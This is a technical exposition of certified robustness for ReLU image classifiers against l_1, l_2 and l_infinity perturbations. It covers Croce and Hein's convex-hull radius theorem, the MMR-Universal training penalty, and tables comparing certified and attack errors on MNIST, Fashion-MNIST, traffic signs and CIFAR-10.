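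Suppose a classifier's decision is constant on an l_1 ball of radius ε_1 and on an l_infinity ball of radius ε_infinity around the same input. Croce and Hein first asked for the largest l_p ball, with p between 1 and infinity, on which the decision must then also be constant. The answer depends on whether the classifier is affine. At the radii they used, the l_2 ball is at least three times as large for an affine classifier as for an arbitrary one.

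### What the union guarantees

Assume that neither ball contains the other, so that ε_infinity < ε_1 < d·ε_infinity. By the earlier conditions for one ball to fit inside another, an l_p ball fits inside at least one of the two, and the decision is constant on it, if its radius is at most

max(ε_infinity, ε_1 / d^(1 − 1/p)).

Croce and Hein call this bound naive, because it uses only one ball at a time. A perturbation outside the union has to leave both balls at once, so its largest entry must exceed ε_infinity and its entries must also add up to more than ε_1 in absolute value. The cheapest way to do both is to set one entry to ε_infinity and spread the remaining ε_1 − ε_infinity evenly over the other d − 1 entries, since an even spread has the smallest l_p norm for a given sum. The exact radius is the l_p norm of that perturbation:

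(ε_infinity^p + (ε_1 − ε_infinity)^p / (d − 1)^(p − 1))^(1/p).

This is the paper's Proposition 3.1. With the MNIST radii of 1 and 0.1, the perturbation changes one pixel by 0.1 and each of the other 783 by about 0.00115, and its l_2 norm is 0.105. The exact calculation therefore improves very little on the naive bound of 0.100. With more pixels, the attacker could spread the same total change more thinly, and the radius would be even smaller.

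### What the hull guarantees

In three dimensions, the l_1 ball is an octahedron and the l_infinity ball is a cube. If neither contains the other, the six tips of the octahedron poke out through the faces of the cube. The union has dents between the tips and the cube's edges, and the convex hull fills them in.

If an affine classifier is guaranteed not to change its decision on either ball, the guarantee also holds on their convex hull. The classifier separates the predicted class from each rival with a hyperplane. When both balls lie on the same side of a hyperplane, so does every line segment between a point of one and a point of the other, and these segments make up the whole hull.

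Theorem 3.1 of Croce and Hein gives the radius of the largest l_p ball inside the hull:

ε_1 / (ε_1/ε_infinity − α + α^q)^(1/q), with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

where α is the fractional part of ε_1/ε_infinity. For MNIST the ratio is 10, so α is 0 and the l_2 radius is 1/√10, or about 0.316. For CIFAR-10 the ratio is 255, α is again 0, and the l_2 radius is 2/√255, or about 0.125. The formula also behaves as it should at the two ends, approaching ε_1 as p falls to 1 and ε_infinity as p grows.

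| Data set | d | ε_1 | ε_infinity | l_2 radius, naive | l_2 radius, union | l_2 radius, hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2 | 2/255 | 0.0361 | 0.0368 | 0.125 |

All three radii are valid for an affine classifier, but only the first two hold for an arbitrary one.

### The proof through the hull's faces

The point on the hull's surface closest to the centre lies on one of the hull's flat faces, so the proof works out the form of those faces. Each face lies on a hyperplane through d corners of the two balls. The l_1 ball has 2d corners, each with a single non-zero entry of ε_1 or −ε_1. The l_infinity ball has 2^d corners, where each entry is either ε_infinity or −ε_infinity.

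We can write the hyperplane as v·δ = 1. Its l_p distance from the centre is then 1/‖v‖_q, by the formula for the distance from a point to a hyperplane, so we need to find the weights v.

1. The hyperplane cannot cut through the inside of either ball. Its l_1 distance, 1/‖v‖_infinity, is therefore at least ε_1, and its l_infinity distance, 1/‖v‖_1, is at least ε_infinity. So no weight is larger than 1/ε_1 in absolute value, and the absolute weights add up to at most 1/ε_infinity.
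2. By symmetry, it is enough to look at faces whose l_1 corners are positive. If such a face contains the l_1 corner in coordinate j, then v_j·ε_1 = 1, so that weight has the largest value allowed, 1/ε_1.
3. Suppose the face contains h corners of the l_1 ball. The other d − h corners come from the l_infinity ball, and each can satisfy the equation only if its signs match the signs of all the non-zero weights. If two or more weights were non-zero outside the h coordinates, all these corners would have to agree on the signs in those places, and they could no longer determine the hyperplane. Only one further weight can be non-zero, and it equals 1/ε_infinity − h/ε_1.
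4. That last weight cannot exceed 1/ε_1 either. This forces h to be k, the whole-number part of ε_1/ε_infinity, and the last weight is α/ε_1. (If α is 0, h can also be k − 1, but the weights come out the same.)

So v has k entries of 1/ε_1, one of α/ε_1, and zeros elsewhere. Its l_q norm is (k + α^q)^(1/q) / ε_1. Since k = ε_1/ε_infinity − α, the inverse of this norm is the radius in the theorem.

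The weights also give a test for whether a perturbation is in the hull. With the MNIST radii, every face has ten weights of 1 or −1, so a perturbation is in the hull exactly when its ten largest absolute changes add up to at most 1. The earlier perturbation, which changes one pixel by 0.15 and 100 others by 0.025, is in neither the l_1 ball nor the l_infinity ball, but its ten largest changes add up to only 0.375, so it is well inside the hull. For the perturbation that limits the union, with one change of 0.1 and 783 of about 0.00115, the ten largest changes add up to about 0.11, so it could be nine times as large and still be in the hull.

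The test also explains why d does not appear in the formula. The shortest way out of the MNIST hull in l_2 is to change ten pixels by slightly more than 0.1 each. A larger image has more sets of ten pixels to choose from, but the distance is the same for each. Spreading the change over more pixels shrinks the union's radius in high dimensions, but it doesn't shorten the distance here because only the ten largest changes count.

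### A geometric mean, and the largest gain

For l_2, the hull radius is ε_1 / √(k + α²). Since α² differs from α by at most 1/4, k + α² is almost the same as ε_1/ε_infinity, and replacing one by the other gives

ε_1 / √(ε_1/ε_infinity) = √(ε_1·ε_infinity).

The l_2 radius is approximately the geometric mean of the l_1 and l_infinity radii. The approximation is exact when the ratio ε_1/ε_infinity is a whole number and slightly too small otherwise. For the traffic signs, with radii of 3 and 4/255, the ratio is 191.25, and the approximation is about 0.0001 below the exact value of 0.2170. For general p, the same approximation gives a radius of ε_1^(1/p) · ε_infinity^(1 − 1/p).

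Croce and Hein used the approximation to choose their radii. They took ε_2 and ε_infinity mostly from earlier papers, then set ε_1 so that the geometric mean was slightly above ε_2. The values of ε_2 for MNIST, the traffic signs and CIFAR-10 are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the corresponding hull radii are 0.316, 0.217 and 0.125.

How much the hull adds to the union depends on the ratio r = ε_1/ε_infinity. Dividing the approximate hull radius by the union radius and squaring the result gives

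r / (1 + (r − 1)²/(d − 1)).

The derivative of this expression has the same sign as d − r², so the gain is largest at r = √d. The squared gain there is (√d + 1)/2, so the largest gain grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of inputs, d. With d = 784, the best ratio r is 28, and the hull radius is about 3.8 times the union radius. With d = 3,072, the best ratio is about 55, and the gain is about 5.3 times.

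The radii in the experiments are not at this optimum. The ratio of 10 for MNIST is too small and the ratio of 255 for CIFAR-10 is too large, with gains of about 3.0 and 3.4 times respectively. If ε_1 is close to ε_infinity or to d times ε_infinity, one ball nearly contains the other, so the hull adds little to their union.

### From affine classifiers to ReLU networks

A ReLU network is affine only within a linear region, so safety in the two balls is not enough for the hull argument. Theorem 4.1 adds the missing condition by treating the hyperplanes that bound the linear region in the same way as the decision hyperplanes. For a correctly classified input x, let

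- ρ_1 be the smaller of d_B(x) and d_D(x), both measured in l_1, and
- ρ_infinity be the smaller of d_B(x) and d_D(x), both measured in l_infinity.

The theorem states that, for every p between 1 and infinity, no perturbation changes the decision if its l_p norm is below

ρ_1 / (ρ_1/ρ_infinity − α + α^q)^(1/q),

where α is now the fractional part of ρ_1/ρ_infinity.

The proof combines the two earlier results. By the definition of ρ_1 and ρ_infinity, none of the N region hyperplanes or the decision hyperplanes crosses the interior of either ball. Each hyperplane therefore has both balls, and so their convex hull, on one side. The l_p distance from x to each hyperplane is then at least the hull radius, so d_B and d_D in l_p are at least that large. By the single-norm guarantee of Croce and colleagues, a decision is safe up to the smaller of d_B and d_D, so it is safe up to at least the hull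 radius.

The theorem doesn't need to assume that neither ball contains the other, because the distances are measured to hyperplanes. A hyperplane with weights w is ‖w‖_1/‖w‖_infinity times as far away in l_1 as in l_infinity. That factor is always between 1 and d, so the ratio of ρ_1 to ρ_infinity must be too.

The theorem has little practical use for a single input and a single p, because the weights that give the l_1 and l_infinity distances also give the l_p distances directly, and the proof shows that the direct answer is never worse. The theorem is useful in training, because a penalty that pushes every nearby hyperplane away in l_1 and l_infinity also pushes it away in all the norms between, by an amount that does not shrink as the images get larger.

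The condition on the region hyperplanes is strict. Suppose a verifier proves that a network's decision is constant on the l_1 ball of radius 1 and the l_infinity ball of radius 0.1 around an MNIST picture. If some units switch inside those balls, the network isn't affine there, and the two proofs together guarantee an l_2 radius of only 0.105. Guaranteeing 0.316 without a separate l_2 proof would require every unit to keep its state over both balls. Even the MNIST network that Croce and colleagues trained with MMR, with an average region-based radius of 0.22, usually fails this condition.

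### The two-unit network in l_2

The network with two hidden units from the previous section shows the theorem at work. In its first version, the decision hyperplane is the nearest one to (1, 1) in both norms, with ρ_1 = 0.4 and ρ_infinity = 0.32. The ratio is 1.25, so k = 1 and α = 0.25. In l_2, the three answers are:

- naive bound: 0.32
- union: √(0.32² + 0.08²) ≈ 0.330
- hull: 0.4 / √(1 + 0.25²) ≈ 0.388

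The hull radius is also the true Euclidean distance from (1, 1) to the decision line. The margin at that point is 0.8, and dividing it by the Euclidean length of the weights, (2, 0.5), gives 0.388. In two dimensions the hull is an octagon, and the decision line runs along one of its sides. The union has a dent along that side, so its radius is smaller than the true distance.

The second version replaces the constant 1.2 with 0.2, and its nearest hyperplane depends on the norm. In l_1 the decision hyperplane is nearest, at a distance of 0.9, but in l_infinity the first unit's hyperplane is nearest, at 0.5. The theorem guarantees an l_2 radius of 0.9 / √(1 + 0.8²) ≈ 0.703. The direct l_2 calculation gives 0.707, and the true distance to the decision boundary is about 0.877. The guarantee is valid but smaller than the true distance, mostly because it cannot extend past the hyperplane where the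 first unit switches off.

The hull formula can give a wrong radius if it is applied to the true distances, which an exact verifier could supply, without accounting for the region hyperplanes. In the second version, the true distances are 0.9 in l_1 and about 0.867 in l_infinity. The formula would give an l_2 radius of about 0.899, but a perturbation of length 0.877 already reaches the decision boundary. The union's radius, about 0.867, is still correct.

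The error comes from mixtures of safe perturbations:

| Change to (1, 1) | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Lower x_1 by 0.89 | 0.02 | unchanged |
| Lower both coordinates by 0.86 | 0.37 | unchanged |
| 90% of the first change plus 10% of the second | −0.017 | changed |

The first change is inside the safe l_1 ball, and the second is inside the safe l_infinity ball. The second is harmless only because it switches off the first hidden unit. If the affine function that holds near (1, 1) still applied there, the margin would be −0.35. The mixture, which lies in the hull but in neither ball, lowers x_1 by 0.887 and x_2 by 0.086. This isn't enough to switch off the first unit, so the mixture lacks the increase in margin that makes the second change harmless.

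### Affine attacks

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied attackers who combine perturbations from two sets. For each input, an affine attacker chooses a number β between 0 and 1, then adds β times a perturbation from the first set to (1 − β) times one from the second. When the sets are an l_1 ball and an l_infinity ball, the attacker's possible perturbations form exactly the convex hull of the two balls.

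They proved that, on a linear classifier, an affine attacker who mixes perturbations from two l_p balls causes the same error rate as an attacker who has to choose one ball. A perturbation δ changes the classifier's output by w·δ. For a mixture, this is a weighted average of the changes that the two perturbations would cause at full strength, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. The proof also covers models that are linear within the two balls around each data point, which is close to the condition that Theorem 4.1 imposes on a ReLU network. Croce and Hein add the exact size of the l_p balls in the hull and a way to check the condition.

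Mixtures of this kind were already implicit in earlier work on linear classifiers. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, matched the training penalty to the attacker's norm: a penalty on ‖w‖_infinity against attackers limited in l_1, and a penalty on ‖w‖_1 against attackers limited in l_infinity. In tests on spam and malicious PDF files, where the attacker changes only a few features, the classifier with the ‖w‖_infinity penalty lost accuracy most slowly. They also proposed an "octagonal" penalty,

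(1 − ρ)·‖w‖_1 + ρ·‖w‖_infinity, with ρ between 0 and 1,

to get classifiers with many zero weights that were still reasonably secure. By Hölder's inequality, this penalty is also the most that an attacker can change w·x by mixing perturbations from the two unit balls in the fixed proportions 1 − ρ and ρ. A reviewer of Tramèr and Boneh's paper for NeurIPS (2019), another machine learning conference, credited Demontis and colleagues with having investigated affine attacks on linear classifiers before them.

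Against non-linear classifiers, an affine attacker can do more damage than one who must choose a single ball. Tramèr and Boneh constructed a classification task with labels +1 and −1 on the same artificial data that they used to prove a trade-off between robustness in different norms. One feature, x_0, equals the label with probability about 97.7%. The other d features, where d is at least 200, each have a mean of 2/√d times the label and a variance of 1, so they are almost useless individually but informative as a sum. The attacker's radii are 3 in l_1 and 3/√d in l_infinity.

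A classifier that uses only the sign of x_0 and the sum of the other features has an error of at most 35% against the union. The l_infinity attacker can shift the sum but cannot flip the sign of x_0, and an l_1 attacker that flips the sign has too little budget left to change the sum much. An affine attacker can combine the two attacks, using one third of the l_1 budget to set x_0 to zero and two thirds of the l_infinity budget to move the mean of every other feature to zero. The altered input then contains no information about the label, so every classifier has an error of at least 50%.

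Real networks were much closer to the linear case. Tramèr and Boneh trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 against l_infinity perturbations of up to 4/255 and l_1 perturbations of up to 2000/255, using whichever was more damaging for each training picture. They then attacked 1,000 test pictures.

| Data set and perturbations | Accuracy against the union | Accuracy against the affine attack |
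|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_infinity and l_1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, l_infinity and rotations or shifts | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| MNIST, l_infinity and rotations or shifts | 83.8% | 62.6% |

Tramèr and Boneh took the first row to agree with the linear result, and concluded that mixtures of l_p perturbations are no stronger than the union. The drop is small given how much more room the attacker has. At these radii, the largest l_2 ball inside the hull has a radius of about 0.35, compared with 0.14 for the union. But accuracy did fall by 3.1 points, or 31 pictures in 1,000. Some of those pictures may be vulnerable only to mixtures, as in the two-unit network, or the affine attack may have found adversarial examples within the two balls that the separate attacks had missed. The true effect could also be larger, because 58.0% is the network's accuracy against only one attack. Tramèr and Boneh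 left out the l_p mixtures on MNIST, where their networks had learned to hide the gradients that such attacks follow.

The larger drops for rotations and shifts have a different cause. Tramèr and Boneh proved that combining them with l_infinity noise can make a stronger attack than either alone, even on a linear classifier. Moving a picture differs from adding a perturbation from a ball, and halving the allowed movement need not halve the damage. An attacker may achieve the worst effect with a small movement and use the rest of the budget for noise.

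*Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* uses the hull only where the network is affine. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) applies it more loosely, treating the hull radius as "at least a rule of thumb" for the robustness of ReLU networks in the norms between l_1 and l_infinity. It therefore introduces adversarial training against only l_1 and l_infinity attacks. The rule of thumb can justify this training, but the two-unit network shows that it cannot serve as a certificate.

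## 2019 to 2020: MMR-Universal and its certified results

Theorem 4.1 reduces covering infinitely many norms to moving hyperplanes away from the training points, with distance measured in two of those norms. Croce and Hein used this result to build MMR-Universal, which applies the penalty of Croce and colleagues in l_1 and l_infinity at the same time. They trained a small convolutional network on each of four image datasets and counted how many test images they could prove safe in an l_1, an l_2 and an l_infinity ball at once.

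### The penalty, term by term

Take a training point x with true class y, one of K classes. For p = 1 and for p = infinity, let

M_p(x) = (1/k_B)·Σ max(0, 1 − d_B,p^i(x)/γ_p) + (1/(K − 1))·Σ max(0, 1 − d_D±,p^i(x)/γ_p).

The first sum runs over the k_B region hyperplanes nearest to x in the l_p norm, and d_B,p^i is the distance to the i-th nearest. The second sum runs over all K − 1 decision hyperplanes between the true class and a rival. Their distances d_D±,p^i are signed, as in the single-norm penalty. The number γ_p is the target distance in that norm. The penalty is then

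MMR-Universal(x) = λ_1·M_1(x) + λ_infinity·M_infinity(x),

and training adds it to the cross-entropy loss. The weights λ_1 and λ_infinity balance the two norms against each other and against the ordinary loss.

MMR-Universal therefore has four kinds of term, a boundary term and a decision term for each of l_1 and l_infinity. Each norm has one target for both terms, whereas the single-norm penalty had separate targets for region boundaries and decision hyperplanes. There is no l_2 term because the hull theorem covers every norm between l_1 and l_infinity, including l_2. The second norm adds little computation because the same forward pass gives the hyperplane weights for both norms, and only the dual norm changes.

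Because the distances depend on dual norms, the l_1 terms penalise any single large weight and the l_infinity terms penalise a large sum of absolute weights. The hyperplane from the first section, with one weight of 1 and 783 weights of 0.1, was 2 away in l_1 but only about 0.025 away in l_infinity. With targets of 1 for l_1 and 0.15 for l_infinity, its l_1 term is zero and its l_infinity term is about 0.83. The two norms can rank hyperplanes differently, so the k_B nearest in l_1 may not be the k_B nearest in l_infinity.

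The table evaluates the penalty for the first version of the two-unit network at (1, 1), assuming the network's prediction is correct. The targets are γ_1 = 1 and γ_infinity = 0.5, and k_B = 1.

| Term | Distance | Target | Value before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary, l_1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boundary, l_infinity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Decision, l_1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Decision, l_infinity | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.36 |

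The boundary terms vanish because the linear region already extends as far as the targets require, but the decision hyperplane is too close. With the weights that Croce and Hein used for MNIST, λ_1 = 3 and λ_infinity = 12, the penalty is 3 · 0.6 + 12 · 0.36 = 6.12, and most of it comes from the l_infinity term. In the second version of the network, where the decision distances are 0.9 and 0.72, only the l_1 decision term remains, at 0.1. If that term fell to zero, Theorem 4.1 would guarantee an l_2 radius of at least 1/√2, or about 0.71.

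### The training recipe

Croce and Hein used the convolutional architecture of Wong and Kolter, as in the single-norm experiments. They trained each network for 100 epochs, or passes through the training set, in batches of 128 images. They optimised with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, using a learning rate of 0.0005 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 0.001 for the traffic signs and CIFAR-10. They divided the rate by ten for the last ten epochs. On CIFAR-10 they also randomly cropped and mirrored the training images.

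Two settings changed during training, and both changes made it more stable. The number of region hyperplanes, k_B, fell steadily from 20% of the number of hidden units to 5%, or from about 961 to about 240 on the MNIST network, which has 4,804 hidden units. The weights λ_1 and λ_infinity rose from a tenth of their final values to their full values over the first ten epochs, so the network could begin to learn the classes before the penalty took full effect.

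These shares of hyperplanes are about twice as large as in the single-norm experiments. Moving many hyperplanes also changes the neighbouring regions, which matters when a verifier has to check points outside the region of x, where Theorem 4.1 gives no guarantee.

Croce and Hein searched over a grid of values for γ_1, γ_infinity, λ_1 and λ_infinity on every data set. The best targets were usually between one and two times the radius they meant to certify. The best weights varied more. λ_1 was 1 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on the other data sets, while λ_infinity was 12 on MNIST and the traffic signs, 40 on Fashion-MNIST and 6 on CIFAR-10. The sample command in their released code uses the same MNIST weights, with targets of 1.0 in l_1 and 0.15 in l_infinity. With these targets, a training digit at which every term is zero would have a guaranteed l_2 radius of about 0.39 by the hull formula, somewhat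 above the 0.3 at which they tested.

They also tracked the errors during training, using only the relaxation as verifier. The ordinary test error kept falling on all four data sets, and the certified errors in each norm and for the union generally fell with it. The finished networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones.

### Three balls, two verifiers

Theorem 4.1 motivates the penalty, but Croce and Hein did not use the theorem to compute the certificates they reported. A bound confined to one linear region is often weak, as the earlier l_2 results for MMR had shown, so they ran general verifiers on the trained networks for each l_p ball separately.

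Croce and Hein applied Wong and Kolter's relaxation to the l_1, l_2 and l_infinity balls around each of the first 1,000 test images. For l_infinity, they also ran the mixed-integer program of Tjeng and colleagues, with a limit of 120 seconds per image.

The attack error comes from several attacks on the same 1,000 pictures. PGD and the fast adaptive boundary attack both ran in all three norms, with 100 steps and 10 random restarts. The fast adaptive boundary attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, rather than searching within a fixed ball. For l_infinity, the evaluation also used adversarial examples from the mixed-integer program, and for l_2 it used an attack that explores linear regions. The ordinary test error covers the full test set, so subtracting it from the other two figures gives only approximate shares.

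### What MMR-Universal achieved

The attack and certified errors below are for the union of the three balls, and all errors are in percent.

| Data set | l_1 radius | l_2 radius | l_infinity radius | Test error | Attack error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.04 | 12.4 | 20.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 18.57 | 43.5 | 52.9 |
| German Traffic Signs | 3 | 0.2 | 4/255 | 15.98 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
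| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.1 | 2/255 | 46.96 | 63.8 | 64.6 |

On MNIST, the network classified 792 of the 1,000 digits correctly and the verifiers proved each of them safe in all three balls. On CIFAR-10, the number was 354. For comparison, a program that returns the same class for every picture has a certified error of 90% at any radius on ten equally common classes, because no attack can change its answer. All three networks for ten-class data sets are well below that. The CIFAR-10 network has the highest certified error of the three, and nearly three quarters of that error comes from pictures it gets wrong without any attack.

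Certified error was highest in l_1 on every dataset except CIFAR-10. On MNIST it was 20.8% in l_1, 10.4% in l_2 and 12.4% in l_infinity. The union error was also 20.8%, so every digit with an l_1 certificate had the other two as well. On Fashion-MNIST and the traffic signs, the l_1 errors were 52.4% and 51.5%, just below the union errors. On CIFAR-10, the error was highest in l_infinity, at 63.8%, with l_1 close behind at 63.4%. The union error is little higher than the worst single-norm error because the images that lack a certificate in one norm are mostly the same ones that lack it in another.

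With 1,000 pictures, these percentages have a standard error of roughly 1.3 to 1.6 points, which is small compared with the differences between MMR-Universal and the other methods. Croce and Hein also trained a larger architecture, but it did not improve the results significantly. When they certified this larger network with the relaxation alone, its union errors were 48.8% on MNIST, 64.5% on Fashion-MNIST, 60.1% on the traffic signs and 69.9% on CIFAR-10.

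### The same test for other training methods

Croce and Hein ran the same attacks and verifiers on ten other networks per data set, most of which Croce and colleagues had trained for a single norm. For adversarial training in all three norms, Croce and Hein used what Tramèr and Boneh call the "max" strategy, which runs PGD in each norm on every training picture and then trains on the adversarial example with the highest loss. The "avg" strategy trains on all the adversarial examples. Each cell below gives the test error, then the attack error and the certified error for the union.

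| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 / 88.5 / 100 | 9.32 / 100 / 100 | 6.77 / 71.5 / 100 | 23.29 / 88.6 / 100 |
| Adversarial, l_infinity | 0.82 / 4.7 / 100 | 11.54 / 26.3 / 100 | 6.83 / 64.0 / 100 | 27.06 / 52.5 / 100 |
| Adversarial, l_2 | 0.87 / 25.9 / 100 | 8.10 / 98.8 / 100 | 8.76 / 59.0 / 100 | 25.84 / 62.1 / 100 |
| Adversarial, all three norms | 0.80 / 4.9 / 100 | 14.13 / 29.6 / 100 | 8.80 / 45.2 / 100 | 35.41 / 57.1 / 100 |
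| Wong–Kolter, l_infinity | 1.21 / 4.8 / 100 | 21.73 / 43.6 / 100 | 15.57 / 87.8 / 100 | 38.91 / 51.9 / 100 |
| Wong–Kolter, l_2 | 1.11 / 10.3 / 100 | 13.08 / 66.7 / 86.8 | 14.35 / 57.6 / 100 | 40.24 / 54.0 / 100 |
| MMR, l_infinity | 1.65 / 10.4 / 100 | 14.51 / 36.7 / 100 | 13.32 / 71.3 / 99.6 | 34.61 / 58.7 / 100 |
| MMR, l_2 | 2.57 / 78.6 / 99.9 | 12.85 / 95.8 / 100 | 14.21 / 62.6 / 80.9 | 40.93 / 72.9 / 98.0 |
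| MMR with adversarial, l_infinity | 1.19 / 4.1 / 100 | 14.52 / 31.8 / 100 | 14.89 / 82.8 / 100 | 35.38 / 50.8 / 100 |
| MMR with adversarial, l_2 | 1.73 / 15.3 / 99.9 | 13.40 / 66.5 / 99.1 | 15.34 / 58.1 / 84.8 | 37.78 / 61.3 / 99.9 |

In 37 of the 40 cells, the certified error is at least 98%. The exceptions are Wong–Kolter training in l_2 on Fashion-MNIST, at 86.8%, and the two l_2 versions of MMR on the traffic signs, at 80.9% and 84.8%. The Fashion-MNIST result is only a little better than the 90% error of a program that always gives the same answer. All three are at least about 28 points above MMR-Universal's certified error on the same data.

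Croce and Hein concluded that MMR-Universal was the only method at the time with non-trivial guarantees for several balls, none of which contains another. The table supports this for 2020 if the claim is about all four data sets. MMR-Universal is no longer the only such method, since *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) reports union certificates for CIFAR-10 networks trained with radii of 1.0 in l_1, 0.5 in l_2 and 8/255 in l_infinity.

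On the traffic signs, the certified error of MMR-Universal, 52.4%, is below the attack error of every other network except the one with adversarial training in all three norms. This is a stronger result than a lower certified error alone, because better verifiers could not change the ranking. The attacks already make each of the other nine networks misclassify more images than MMR-Universal possibly could on this test set. The same argument puts MMR-Universal ahead of five networks on Fashion-MNIST, three on MNIST and two on CIFAR-10. For the rest, the ranges between attack error and certified error overlap, so the true order is unknown.

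The network adversarially trained in all three norms had a lower test error and a lower attack error than MMR-Universal on every data set. On MNIST, its true robust error for the union is known only to be between 4.9% and 100%, while that of MMR-Universal is between 12.4% and 20.8%. The adversarially trained network may well be more robust, and MMR-Universal has the advantage only for someone who needs a proof.

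Training with MMR-Universal lowers ordinary accuracy. Croce and Hein described its test error as slightly higher than that of other methods with provable guarantees. This fits the results on traffic signs, where its error was 0.4 points above the next highest, and on Fashion-MNIST one Wong–Kolter network had a higher error. On CIFAR-10, however, MMR-Universal misclassified 46.96% of the pictures, six points more than any other network in the table and twice as many as the ordinary one.

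### Why certificates in one norm do not carry over

The next table breaks the certified error down by norm. Each cell gives the figures for l_1, l_2 and l_infinity in that order. (The l_2 figures differ somewhat from those that Croce and colleagues published, which covered the full test sets.)

| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, all three norms | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 98.6 | 100 / 93.7 / 79.4 | 100 / 88.2 / 76.8 |
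| Wong–Kolter, l_infinity | 100 / 100 / 4.4 | 100 / 99.2 / 32.4 | 100 / 77.7 / 36.6 | 100 / 66.1 / 48.0 |
| Wong–Kolter, l_2 | 100 / 6.6 / 10.3 | 19.8 / 19.9 / 86.8 | 100 / 35.3 / 63.0 | 100 / 49.3 / 54.7 |
| MMR, l_infinity | 100 / 100 / 6.0 | 100 / 100 / 33.6 | 99.6 / 41.7 / 49.6 | 100 / 68.4 / 61.0 |
| MMR, l_2 | 62.3 / 14.3 / 99.9 | 39.4 / 33.2 / 100 | 80.4 / 36.6 / 63.6 | 98.0 / 56.3 / 86.1 |
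| MMR with adversarial, l_infinity | 100 / 100 / 3.6 | 100 / 100 / 30.7 | 100 / 44.7 / 38.4 | 100 / 84.7 / 54.2 |
| MMR with adversarial, l_2 | 99.9 / 12.1 / 76.8 | 55.4 / 37.8 / 99.1 | 84.3 / 33.8 / 60.2 | 99.9 / 54.2 / 74.1 |
| MMR-Universal | 20.8 / 10.4 / 12.4 | 52.4 / 37.4 / 44.3 | 51.5 / 34.6 / 47.0 | 63.4 / 53.6 / 63.8 |

Of the 24 networks trained with Wong–Kolter or one of the two single-norm versions of MMR, 21 had a certified error of at least 98% for the union. The l_1 ball alone was enough to cause this in 18 cases, and the l_infinity ball in the other three. On MNIST, Wong–Kolter training in l_2 came close to a certificate for the union, with certified errors of 6.6% in l_2 and 10.3% in l_infinity, but the verifier could not prove any image safe in l_1.

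The geometry of a single hyperplane partly explains this. A hyperplane can be as close in l_1 as in l_infinity, so moving every hyperplane to an l_infinity distance of 0.1 on MNIST guarantees an l_1 distance of only 0.1, a tenth of the radius that the l_1 certificate requires. On CIFAR-10 the guarantee is 1/255 of the required radius. Training in l_2 falls short in both other norms. An l_2 distance of 0.3 on MNIST guarantees 0.3 in l_1, where the certificate needs 1, and about 0.011 in l_infinity, where it needs 0.1. These are worst cases, and a trained network can do better, as the 19.8% in l_1 for Wong–Kolter training in l_2 on Fashion-MNIST shows. The choice of verifier also matters, because the exact one was used only for l_infinity.

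The l_2 results are the experiments' most direct evidence for the hull idea. MMR-Universal has no l_2 term, yet its certified l_2 error was lower than that of MMR trained for l_2 on three of the four data sets: 10.4% against 14.3% on MNIST, 34.6% against 36.6% on the traffic signs, and 53.6% against 56.3% on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST it was higher, at 37.4% against 33.2%. The two training methods also differed in other ways, such as the number of hyperplanes they moved, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the two norms. It does show that training without an l_2 term can give l_2 certificates about as good as the usual ones.

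Adding a second norm hurt the certified results more in l_infinity. On MNIST, the certified error was 12.4% for MMR-Universal and 6.0% for MMR trained for l_infinity alone. MMR-Universal also had a higher error on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but a slightly lower one on the traffic signs, at 47.0% against 49.6%.

### Adversarial examples that hardly overlap

Part of the difficulty may come from the perturbations themselves. When Croce and Hein attacked the ordinary networks with PGD, the l_1 and l_infinity adversarial examples did not overlap, and the l_1 and l_2 examples rarely did. The l_2 ball contained 4.5% of the l_1 examples on MNIST, 7.4% on Fashion-MNIST and none on the other datasets, while the l_1 ball contained none of the l_2 examples.

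This separation partly reflects how PGD works. In l_infinity, each step changes the pixels by the same amount in directions set by the signs of the gradient, so the total change quickly becomes much larger than the l_1 radius. In l_1, each step on MNIST concentrates the change on about 1% of the pixels. The attack also uses its whole perturbation budget even when less would be enough, so this test would not have found a smaller perturbation within both balls that might have fooled the same network.

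The attack errors in the separate norms are better evidence that the threats are distinct. On the traffic signs, attacks on the Wong–Kolter network for l_infinity reached an error of 36.1% in l_infinity but 87.8% in l_1. The ordinary network had an l_1 attack error of only 60.5%. All three networks with certified training for l_infinity were above that figure, so protection in one norm may have left them more exposed in another. (Attack errors are only lower bounds, and these networks also made about twice as many mistakes without an attack.)

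On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the l_infinity ball contained every l_2 adversarial example that PGD found, but this did not help with certification. All six networks with certified training for l_infinity on these data sets had certified l_2 errors above 99%, although their errors under attack were only 2.4% to 5.2% on MNIST and 22.9% to 30.5% on Fashion-MNIST. The l_infinity certificates do not cover the l_2 ball of radius 0.3, because that ball also includes perturbations that change a single pixel by three times the l_infinity limit.

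Croce and Hein also tested whether MMR in one norm and adversarial training in the other could replace the double penalty. On MNIST, MMR in l_1 with adversarial training in l_infinity gave a test error of 0.99% and certified errors of 15.7% in l_1, 25.4% in l_2 and 100% in l_infinity. MMR in l_infinity with adversarial training in l_1 gave certified errors of 30.2% in l_infinity and 100% in both l_1 and l_2. Both combinations therefore had a certified error of 100% for the union, although their attack errors for the union, 9.4% and 5.6%, were lower than MMR-Universal's 12.4%.

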